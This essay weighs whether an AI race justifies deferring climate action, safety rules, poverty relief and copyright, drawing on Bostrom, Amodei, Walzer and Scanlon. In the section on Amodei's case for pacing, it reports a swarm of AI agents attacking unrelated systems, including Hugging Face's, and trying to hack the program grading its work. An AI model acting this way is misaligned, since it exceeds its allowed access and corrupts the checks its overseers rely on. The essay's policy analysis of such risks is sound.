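In 2024 an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could supply the energy AI needs and still meet its climate goals. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, Schmidt thought the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He thought AI's energy needs would far exceed any savings from better batteries and power lines.

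Each further tonne of emissions adds some warming, whether or not the world has already missed its target. Schmidt's diagnosis also counts against his bet, because if poor organisation is the obstacle, a new invention helps only if it makes clean energy cheap enough for people to adopt without much organising. AI might well design a battery that does this, but it cannot make a government close a profitable coal plant.

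The scientist and author Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, replied that AI's benefits were mostly promises, while the case that it would harm the environment was much stronger. He also thought Schmidt had failed to distinguish between different kinds of AI. Generative AI uses most of the power, but specialised systems seemed more likely to help with the climate and received far less money. Marcus noted Schmidt's large stake in AI companies and said that society, not a few billionaires, should decide whether to make such a bet.

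Some of this is now dated. Marcus cited language models' failures at river-crossing puzzles, but Amodei reported in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by 2026 models wrote most of the code at major AI companies and had made similar gains in biology and physics. General models now look much more capable of helping an energy researcher than they did in 2024. But Marcus's question about who should place the bet does not depend on what the models can do.

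Available estimates suggest that data centres are a small but growing source of emissions. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the industry would emit 2.5 billion tons through 2030, about three times as much as it would have without generative AI. The world emits that much carbon dioxide in about 23 days. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, which might reach 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very fast. Companies have since announced far more construction, so 500 million may be the better estimate.

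The agency also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, such as software that runs factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. That would be several times what the data centres emit, though the agency saw nothing to ensure such wide adoption. The estimate supports Schmidt's hope that AI can help, but it gives little reason to wait, since the savings come from existing AI and don't require a country to win a race to AGI.

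### Four tests for a priority that waits

Four questions help decide whether a priority can wait. Does the harm build up in the meantime? Can anyone undo it later? Will AI lower the cost of dealing with it? Will anyone be obliged to return to the priority? The answers differ a good deal between priorities.

| | Does the harm build up? | Can anyone undo it? | Will AI lower the cost? | Is anyone bound to return? |
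|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climate** | Yes, with each tonne | Only by removing carbon dioxide | Probably for technology, less for politics | Weakly |
| **Safety rules** | Yes, as AI grows more capable | Not after a catastrophe | Partly | No |
| **Poverty** | Yes | Often not | Probably, if the gains spread | Rarely |
| **Copyright** | Yes, as unpaid income | Mostly, with money | A little | Courts, while claims last |

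The harm from delay is easiest to calculate for climate change. Suppose the world keeps emitting 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years while it waits for AI, instead of cutting annual emissions by 2 billion tonnes each year, to 38 billion in the first year and 20 billion in the tenth. Waiting adds 2 billion tonnes in the first year, 4 billion in the second and so on up to 20 billion in the tenth, for a total of 110 billion. The central estimate from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so the ten-year wait adds about 0.05°C.

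That is only the damage done by the end of the wait, when the world that waited is still emitting 40 billion tonnes a year, twice as much as the world that didn't. If AI then makes cutting emissions no easier, and the world that waited cuts them by the same 2 billion tonnes each year, it will reach zero ten years late. By then it will have emitted an extra 400 billion tonnes, adding about 0.18°C of warming.

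Suppose instead that AI ends all emissions at the end of the tenth year. The world that waited would still have emitted 400 billion tonnes, more than the 380 billion that a world cutting from the start would emit before reaching zero. On these figures, waiting can be better for the climate only if AI also makes it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air. At an illustrative $100 a tonne, removing 110 billion tonnes would cost $11 trillion.

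But the race does not require the whole world to stop cutting emissions. If data centres added half a billion tonnes a year for ten years, that would total 5 billion tonnes, or about 0.002°C of warming. The calculation is a strong argument against Schmidt's bet as a general climate policy, but a much weaker one against running some data centres on gas for a while. A gas plant can operate for decades, though, so a government that allows one as a temporary measure needs a closing date it can enforce. The United States has already loosened environmental rules without setting an end date, and a president who calls climate change a hoax is unlikely to feel bound to restore them.

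Safety rules are different because waiting can make them better. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the most serious risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks that under a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of a company's compliance effort could easily go to things that turn out to matter very little. So Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, and left stricter rules for later.

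He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to require outside testing and let the government block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Some safety rules could reasonably wait for better evidence, but not until after advanced AI exists, because a rule about how to build the first superintelligence safely is of no use once someone has built it.

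The case for waiting is strong in theory for poverty. If a health programme saves a life for $5,000 today and AI reduces that to $500 in ten years, a budget of $5 million could save 1,000 people now or 10,000 later. But the 1,000 who die in the meantime gain nothing from the later programme, and a child who is badly malnourished in infancy may never fully recover. Waiting also saves more people only if the government sets the money aside, and governments that postpone aid usually spend the money on something else.

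AI may also make it harder for poor people to get the help they were promised. Amodei fears an economy stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality, where the main difficulty would be sharing the gains. If employers no longer need most people's labour, those people lose one of their ways to demand a share. A government that intends to help later could commit itself before that happens, for example by giving citizens shares in a public fund.

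Copyright is the easiest of the four priorities to defer, because money can repair most of the harm. An author owed $3,000 for a book could be paid ten years late with 5% annual interest, for a total of about $4,900. But that would not help a writer who gave up the profession in the third year. American law also generally gives owners three years to sue over an infringement, so authors told to wait until the race ends could lose their claims. A government could prevent this by pausing the time limit, requiring developers to record which works they used, and making them pay into a fund in the meantime. A company might fairly object that it would then bear most of the cost that the deferral was supposed to spare it.

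### Safety first

The best-known argument for putting safety first comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed in 2002 that societies slow down technologies that raise the risk of human extinction and speed up those that reduce it. He called this differential technological development. He assumes that if science continues, people will eventually invent most things that are possible, so governments have more influence over the order of inventions than over whether they arrive. The order matters because, for example, a vaccine against an engineered virus is much more useful a year before someone can make the virus than a year afterwards. For AI, this means spending more on alignment, security and testing, and less on making models more capable.

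Bostrom also distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, which is a reason to hurry through the dangerous period. For example, the longer humanity stays on one planet with no defence against asteroids, the likelier it is that a large one will hit. A transition risk comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and depends on how well people have prepared, which is a reason to take longer over the step. Bostrom called this a step risk in his book *Superintelligence*, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* explains, and the philosopher Toby Ord later introduced the more common term "transition risk".

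The race creates both state risks and transition risks. Each year of tension between nuclear powers brings some chance of war, which is a state risk, while launching a system that nobody can control is a transition risk. Slowing the race without easing the tension would reduce the risk of launching such a system but prolong the risk of war.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence built today has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and that each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. Waiting one year lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. If all other causes of extinction together carry a risk of 0.1% a year, waiting is clearly worthwhile, and remains so for 22 years, until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If the other causes carry a risk of 1% a year, humanity should wait only one year. Someone who thinks the world is already very dangerous can therefore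 favour speed and still take the risk from AI seriously.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent from deploying AGI. It adds that selfish actors who want to survive should accept an even higher risk, so better safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For example, a government that learns how to halve the risk may launch sooner.

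### Future lives and present ones

How long to wait also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagines a civilisation that spreads through the galaxies around ours. On his most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion human lives that could have been worth living. He still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian who counts possible future people equally would accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

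In the same paper he noted that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but not because it prevents trillions of births. Speed then matters much more, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives get nothing from it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out this second view in detail. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it then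 raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

This result comes from the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would allow a risk of up to 33%. The 97% figure also compares launching now with never launching, whereas a government can usually wait for a safer system. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best length of wait depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting achieves little. The longest waits come at rates of progress between these extremes, but most are still under ten years.

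His model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. In the example with a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a 2.5% death rate gives living people the best chance of reaching a safe launch if it happens at once. At 0.75%, their chance is best if the launch is delayed by about four years. Death rates rise as people age, so his figure is more reasonable for a delay of several decades.

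In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop a system capable of AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks researchers will learn fastest in the first weeks and months after they have such a system, because they can study the real thing. Tests improve the plan, since developers can launch early if the system passes and hold it back if it fails. But this only works if decision-makers are free to act on the results, and a country in a tight race would find it very hard to delay deployment once it had the system.

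According to the paper, people also have different interests in the timing. Someone old, sick or very poor has less to lose from a risky launch and may not live to see a later one. A healthy young person in a rich country has less reason to hurry. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories recommend, it should accept an earlier date.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom called the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic predicted that people would quote its calculations as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it could be one component of a more plausible ethics. According to the preface to the online version, he had also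 planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations, but left that out for length. So his two papers are consistent. Someone who gives even modest weight to future generations will usually want to wait longer than the 2026 figures suggest.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei saw no point in a pause in 2023, when safety researchers could learn little from the models. In his September essay, he wrote that two developments had since convinced him to slow down. One was that AI was speeding up AI research. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the company Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much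 of the internet.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
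3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is harder, partly because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry would first have to agree on what counts as a proper pace. It might measure pace by models' capabilities, the computing power spent on research, or how resources are divided between running current models and developing new ones. Governments would then have to bind companies that refused to join.

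In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a mechanism to control the pace of frontier development. In September he had considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers to stop models that cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. An agency could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. This approach would reward developers for making a model safer, whereas a cap on computing power would slow all companies, however careful they were.

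The speed limit is a compulsory wait before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's account of the speed limit. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) quotes a group that had found, early in November, that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. A six-week delay is substantial, but it slows Anthropic only a little compared with that increase in speed.

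Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a similar essay on the same day as Amodei's second one. They called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that they did not specify a waiting period or who would enforce the limits. Karpf separately asks whether executives should be setting the pace at all.

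### Does the limit bring the race back?

Amodei says any slowdown in democracies has to be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If American companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and possibly dominate democracies militarily.

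The condition conflicts with the extra year or two he wants, since the US government estimated that the American lead was only about eight months in spring 2026. Unless China slows too, the United States would fall 4 to 16 months short of what he thinks it needs.

The proposed speed limit could use up an eight-month American lead within two years. Suppose an American company builds two generations of models a year, each day of waiting costs a day of progress, and China does not slow down. A 60-day wait per generation would then use up 120 days of the lead each year, so the lead would last two years. A 90-day wait would use up 180 days a year, and the lead would last about 16 months. With Anthropic's own 14-day wait, it would last more than eight years. The lead would last longer in each case if slower American releases also slowed the Chinese developers who copy them.

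Once the lead was gone, the condition would require American companies to move as fast as China. The race would resume with more powerful systems and no room for another pause. Officials could also restart the race much earlier by choosing a pessimistic measure of the lead, such as the index on which Kimi K3 was less than two months behind.

Amodei wants tighter export controls to widen the American lead and allow a longer slowdown, but these controls also make Chinese cooperation less likely. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". The observer Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to hold it back. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think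 it was running out of time to act, which would increase the danger of a preventive attack.

The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) objects that Amodei would have the United States hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. That is true, but the US lead limits the risk. Washington could slow down by two months, learn something about China's intentions, and still be about six months ahead if China did not slow down too. Leicht and Singer think China's current refusal reflects its rivalry with the United States and might change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

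Refusing to fall behind is also a weaker commitment than racing to win, because it lets a country go as slowly as its rival rather than as fast as it can. If both countries followed this rule, they could move together at any speed, including a very low one. But they lack a way to slow down together, which is why Amodei's third step matters more to his plan than its place at the end suggests.

His reasons do not clearly support such a strict limit either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A three-month gap would be much less dangerous, unless AI was improving itself so fast that three months had become equivalent to several years. A slowdown that covered self-improvement would make such rapid progress less likely in the United States, though China could still accelerate alone. Whether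 democracies could safely accept a small deficit therefore depends on how fast AI is advancing at the time, which a fixed rule against falling behind does not take into account.

### Keeping options open

One argument for pacing is option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. It matters when one choice is permanent and another is not. For example, a government can repeal a testing law but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

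Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a company launch a powerful system. The launch cannot be reversed, and it has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Launching now has an expected value of 20. If the government waits a year, it loses 10 but learns from tests whether the system is good or bad. It can then approve a good system and refuse a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 10, or 50. The difference of 30 is the net value of keeping the choice open. That value would be smaller if the tests were unreliable, and there would be no gain from waiting if officials planned to approve the launch whatever the tests found.

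A rival can take this choice away by launching its own system during the year. If the probability of that is q, and it leaves the country with −30 on average, then waiting is worth 50(1 − q) − 30q, or 50 − 80q. This is still better than launching immediately if q is below 37.5%. The race reduces the value of waiting in this example, but a government has to think the rival is fairly close to launching before launching immediately becomes the better choice.

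Supporters of racing can appeal to option value too. A country that stays ahead can decide to slow down later, while one that falls far behind may have no influence over the pace. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could also close off options. Governments might exempt military projects, which would drive AI research into secrecy. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jumped when it ended. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could make people unwilling to accept a later one, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

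Some measures keep both choices available with few drawbacks. Amodei says that Anthropic's earlier support for transparency laws, export controls and better data on jobs was meant to "preserve optionality" while the risks were unclear. The slowdown tools that AI companies' employees asked for in July do the same. They oblige nobody to slow down, but a president who decided in 2028 that a slowdown was necessary would need them to check whether anyone else was complying. Singer warns that the science of verification is still in its early stages, so a government that might want those tools in two years has to start funding them now.

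## May the costs of the race be imposed on people who did not choose it?

A government could estimate every probability correctly, find that deferring other priorities prevents more harm than it causes, and still wrong the people who are harmed. Comparing total harms leaves out who bears the losses, whether those people agreed to, and who had the right to decide. Advocates of racing sometimes reply that a country can worry about such things in normal times, but that the race is an emergency.

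### Is the race a supreme emergency?

The best-known account of emergencies that override moral rules comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and applied it to dangers that are both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". The imminent enslavement or massacre of a people would qualify, but losing some territory or paying an indemnity would not, however close it was.

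Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon, and they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. Only a third of those that attacked dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer concludes that Britain could justifiably bomb German cities in those years if there was no other way to keep a real chance of defeating Nazism, though the bombing still meant killing innocent people.

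Permanent rule by a dictatorship with robot soldiers would be horrifying enough to count as an emergency, but losing export markets to Chinese developers or having to follow Chinese technical standards would not. An advocate of the race who appeals to emergency therefore has to show that coming second would lead to subjugation, which is much less certain than lost sales.

The condition of imminence is harder for the race to meet, since the United States is ahead and nobody expects China to dominate it next month. An advocate could answer that a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is near, even if the harm would come years later. If self-improving AI will make somebody's lead permanent in 2028, 2027 may be the last chance to act. This is a reasonable amendment to Walzer's condition, but it makes imminence much easier to claim, because anyone can say that the last chance is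 this year. Americans who believed in the missile gap thought they had very little time. The amended condition could also justify emergency measures against racing, since people who fear that AI will escape human control can say that this is the last chance to stop it.

According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, Walzer also limits his exemption to states that are victims of aggression and about to lose a war. The United States meets neither condition. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether a country's enemies could use the same argument. China has far fewer advanced chips and faces American controls designed to keep it behind, so its leaders could claim an emergency at least as plausibly as Trump could.

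Walzer also withdraws the permission if another way of avoiding the disaster has a reasonable chance of working. The United States can tighten chip controls, protect its models from theft and negotiate with Beijing. Until these measures have failed, necessity cannot justify letting a power plant pollute a town.

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as the way to avoid far more deaths in an invasion of Japan. Walzer replies that the Americans themselves were threatening those deaths by insisting on unconditional surrender, and that they should first have tried to negotiate for less. Similarly, if Beijing is racing because it fears an American policy of seeking global dominance, Washington cannot claim that the resulting danger leaves it no choice. This applies only to the part of the danger that American policy creates, since China has ambitions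 of its own.

Walzer was writing about killing civilians in wartime, and a government needs a much weaker reason to raise electricity bills than to bomb a city. The race could fail Walzer's test for a supreme emergency and still justify many ordinary burdens. But the government then could not set people's rights aside merely by pointing to the danger, and would have to defend each burden as it would any other public policy.

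A company that knows its data centre's turbines will make some neighbours ill needs a better defence than that it did not intend the harm. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) questions how much the same defence excuses in war. It argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, states can justifiably wage war only in such emergencies, because war foreseeably kills innocent people even when soldiers do not aim at them.

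Opponents of the race who see uncontrolled AI as the real emergency also have trouble using the emergency argument, because Walzer had a hostile state in mind. *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2009) examines threats that have no enemy behind them, such as pandemics and earthquakes, and doubts that his position extends to them. An AI that pursued its own goals against human resistance would resemble an enemy more than an earthquake does, but an accident caused by careless engineers would not.

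### An emergency without an end

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. By July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other ways to win, yet the bombing of German cities continued until the spring of 1945. It killed some 300,000 Germans in all, and Walzer says the great majority of the civilians died after the supreme emergency had passed. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's exemption against its critics partly because it is so narrow, but the exemption is no longer narrow if nobody can say when it ends.

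*Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* describes three constitutional models for handling a crisis. A government can act under ordinary law, use special powers that are temporary and conditional, or act outside the law on the ground that necessity permits it. The race fits the second model badly if it has no end point. Even a formal expiry date may not keep emergency powers temporary. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades.

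A deferral justified by an emergency suspends a duty for as long as officials say the emergency lasts. Suppose a government suspends emissions limits for one year, then decides each year whether to renew the suspension. If the chance of renewal is 90% each time, the suspension lasts ten years on average. A ten-year suspension needs a very different justification from a one-year suspension, but residents may only ever hear the argument for one year.

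Walzer did accept that one emergency had become permanent. Nuclear deterrence threatens millions of innocent people, which he considered immoral, but he saw no practical alternative in a world of suspicious states. He thought people could live with it because it did not injure or confine those it threatened. People would not have accepted it for long if it had required governments to lock up millions. An advocate of a permanent AI race who cited deterrence as a precedent would have to account for the people the race already harms, such as families living beside noisy gas turbines.

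### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Political scientists use the term securitization for the process by which governments come to treat an issue as an emergency. In the Copenhagen School's version of the theory, a leader describes something as a threat to the survival of the nation, or of something else people value, and asks for measures outside normal politics. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the description. According to *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, that acceptance legitimizes what the theory calls "the breaking of rules".

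Describing an issue as a matter of national survival changes which arguments people are willing to hear. In ordinary politics, a senator who wants safety tests for AI can ask how much they cost and what they would prevent. When national survival is the subject, the same senator may have to prove that the tests would not help an enemy. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the investor Marc Andreessen said that when he brought up China, policymakers who had favoured regulating AI began to talk instead about helping American companies win.

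The theory also helps explain how such language can hide a weak argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Industry witnesses presented AI as inevitable, but also as so fragile that anything more than very light regulation might stop its progress. The study concludes that tying AI to American democracy and enterprise discouraged criticism. He and Heeks reviewed writing about an "AI cold war" and found that securitization largely drives the comparison, because officials see AI as central to both national security and a contest of ideologies.

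Appeals to the race with China sometimes fail. Supporters of blocking state AI laws said it was necessary to beat China, but the Senate rejected the idea in 2025. Export controls on chips, by contrast, won support from both parties. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that such differences arise partly because people are less resistant to claims about an abstract threat when nothing in their experience contradicts them. Americans can check a promise of cheap power against their electricity bills, but few have any experience that would help them judge warnings about Chinese superintelligence.

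Securitization theory does not show whether a threat is real. Churchill's warnings about Hitler were an attempt at securitization, and they were true. Opponents of the race use the same method when they say that AI could kill everyone and ask for a global ban. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies the theory to AI companies but agrees with them that AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage. She thinks executives could reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed to the race while the United States lagged behind. She did not think this was the case in 2024, and the American lead in late 2026 makes it hard to argue that it is now.

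Werner also observes that Sam Altman, in a newspaper article about the future of AI, used "we" for both himself and the United States. Readers who accept this usage may assume that whatever slows OpenAI also endangers the country. But the people who live near OpenAI's data centres are part of the country too, and their interests can differ from the company's.

### Can small gains outweigh a serious loss?

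T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) uses the following case to test whether benefits to many people can justify a serious harm to one. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that a great many people are watching and that will last another hour. Scanlon thinks they must rescue Jones at once, no matter how many people are watching, because each viewer would lose only some enjoyment and none has a complaint comparable to his.

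A strict supporter of adding up benefits thinks that if Jones's hour of pain is as bad as a million viewers' disappointment, the rescuers should wait once there are more than a million viewers. Most people find this hard to accept. But refusing to add up claims at all seems to leave no reason to save five lives instead of one.

*How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (Alex Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes a middle position. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. People should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, meaning those strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Voorhoeve tests relevance by imagining the claim's holder choosing between their own interest and a stranger's. Someone might be permitted to save their own leg instead of a stranger's life, so saving legs can count against saving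 a life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so preventing headaches doesn't count against saving a life, however many headaches there are.

Suppose a data centre would dry up the wells of 20 families and let ten million people use a slightly better AI system a month sooner. Score each family's loss at 100 and each user's gain at 0.001. Adding up the scores favours building, because the gains total 10,000 and the losses 2,000. Now suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing claim. The users' gains are then too small to count, so the government should not build. If the data centre would also help researchers find a treatment in time to save 50 patients from losing a leg, and each patient's claim is scored at 80, those claims do count. They total 4,000, more than the families' 2,000, so the government should build. The numbers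 are invented, and Voorhoeve gives no formula for how strong a claim must be to be relevant.

On Voorhoeve's account, enough lost legs can outweigh one death, and a larger number of broken fingers might outweigh the legs. Continuing in small steps eventually leads to headaches, but no number of headaches can outweigh the death. This result is odd, but Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on which claims are competing. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, who defends adding up even tiny benefits, points out that countries let traffic move faster than they would if saving lives always came before convenience, which saves many people a few minutes each but kills some.

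Scanlon has an answer to examples like this. He thinks a plan to build new transmitting towers to improve reception can be permissible even if some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, assuming the builders take reasonable precautions and the workers can choose whether to accept the risk. A data centre resembles the towers more than the accident, because its harms come from a long-term project and not from a refusal to help someone already in pain. But people who already lived on the site's boundary did not take a job there. If they cannot afford to move, they have less choice than the workers, so precautions such as quieter cooling and recycled water matter more.

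### When the benefit is unlikely but enormous

Advocates of racing want to prevent domination, which matters far more than a slightly better chatbot. A claim to freedom from domination is certainly strong enough to compete with a claim to clean water. But if a single building lowers the chance of domination by one in a million, each of about 340 million Americans gains only a tiny extra chance of avoiding a terrible loss.

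An expected-value calculation multiplies the two numbers and counts the building as if it spared 340 people. That is roughly right for some risks. If a vaccine protects each person from a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, it will probably save about 340 people, each with as strong a claim as anyone could have. But domination would affect everybody together, so in 999,999 cases out of a million, the families lose their wells and the building makes no difference to who wins.

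Philosophers disagree about how to judge claims under such a risk. Some judge each person's prospects before the outcome is known. On this view, a one-in-a-million chance gives someone a very weak claim against a family that is certain to lose its well, and the families can win regardless of how many Americans there are. Others consider the people who would actually escape domination in the rare case. Those people have strong claims, and the small probability only reduces how much weight the claims get, so a large enough population can outweigh the families.

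The case for racing is stronger when applied to a whole policy. If a national programme to build data centres reduced the chance of domination by one percentage point, each citizen would have a much stronger claim in its favour, and a government could reasonably ask people to bear moderate burdens for that reduction. But the government would also have more choice about where to build, so it should avoid places where the wells would run dry unless it can show that doing so would undermine the programme.

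### If everyone benefits, who should pay?

Advocates can add that the race protects the families too. If the race were lost, they would live under the same foreign domination as everybody else, so it is wrong to say they lose for other people's sake. Some of them may find the exchange worthwhile.

This is a good answer to someone who says the neighbours get nothing, but the protection from a single building is worth very little. If a resident considers domination as bad as losing $10 million, a one-in-a-million reduction in its probability is worth $10 to them. An extra $5 a month on the electricity bill exceeds that within three months. A one-percentage-point reduction from the whole programme would be worth $100,000 to the same person, who might accept a lot of noise in exchange.

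But the resident would get the same protection if the data centre were in another county. The benefit to everyone explains why the country should build it somewhere, and perhaps why everyone should contribute, but not why people on one road should contribute most. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the purpose is to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the whole public should share. The rule would not cover most people who merely live near a noisy building, but the moral reason behind it applies to them too.

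Compensation would reduce the largest individual losses and so weaken the strongest claims against building. It would also test the claim that the race is worth the losses it imposes. Economists sometimes approve a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. But compensation that is never paid does not help the losers. And if the winners could easily pay but refuse, it is reasonable to doubt how much they value the policy.

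Suppose a company pays 2,000 households $20,000 each when it builds a $10 billion data centre. The payments total $40 million, or 0.4% of the cost. If the company and all its competitors did this everywhere, and had to cut their computing power by 0.4% to pay for it, growth in computing power at the recent American rate would make up the loss in less than two days, so the race could hardly justify refusing to pay. Negotiating with every household might take longer, so a standard payment set by law would be better for a country that wants to build quickly.

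Money does not repair every harm. A payment cannot cure asthma, and a family that wants to stay in its home may not consider $20,000 fair compensation for living beside a turbine. A company should first try to prevent such harms. If it cannot, the case for building must be strong enough to justify a loss that nobody can compensate.

Claims by people who lose work to AI are even harder to settle. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, noted in June that the unemployment the public feared had not yet appeared and might never do so. If it does, AI would probably have replaced some of the same workers later even without a race, and for them the race would be responsible for the years of work lost in between. If the race brought the change forward by two years, someone who earned $60,000 a year and could not find other work would lose $120,000. But it would be hard to prove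 which workers lost their jobs because of the race. A government could avoid that problem by helping everyone whose work AI replaces.

A government that promises to compensate people for the costs of the race would have to keep that promise. In 1962 the United States decided that freer trade would benefit the country as a whole, and created a programme to help workers who lost their jobs to imports. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 because Congress let its authority lapse. Workers who are told that the gains from AI will pay for retraining therefore have reason to ask for a fund set up before layoffs begin.

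### The Moon race and its critics

The United States has put a technological race ahead of other priorities before. Americans took the launch of Sputnik in 1957 as proof that their country was falling behind. President Kennedy later answered the Soviet lead in space with the Apollo programme, which aimed to land a man on the Moon before 1970. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the reaction to Sputnik with the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment".

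NASA's spending reached about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, and Apollo took most of it. Two years earlier, in *The Moon-Doggle*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni had argued that the project drew money, and especially scientists and engineers, away from health, education and other needs at home, and that the race let Americans avoid facing those problems. His point about engineers was stronger than his point about money, because Congress could have raised taxes or borrowed to pay for both rockets and schools, but it could not quickly train thousands more engineers.

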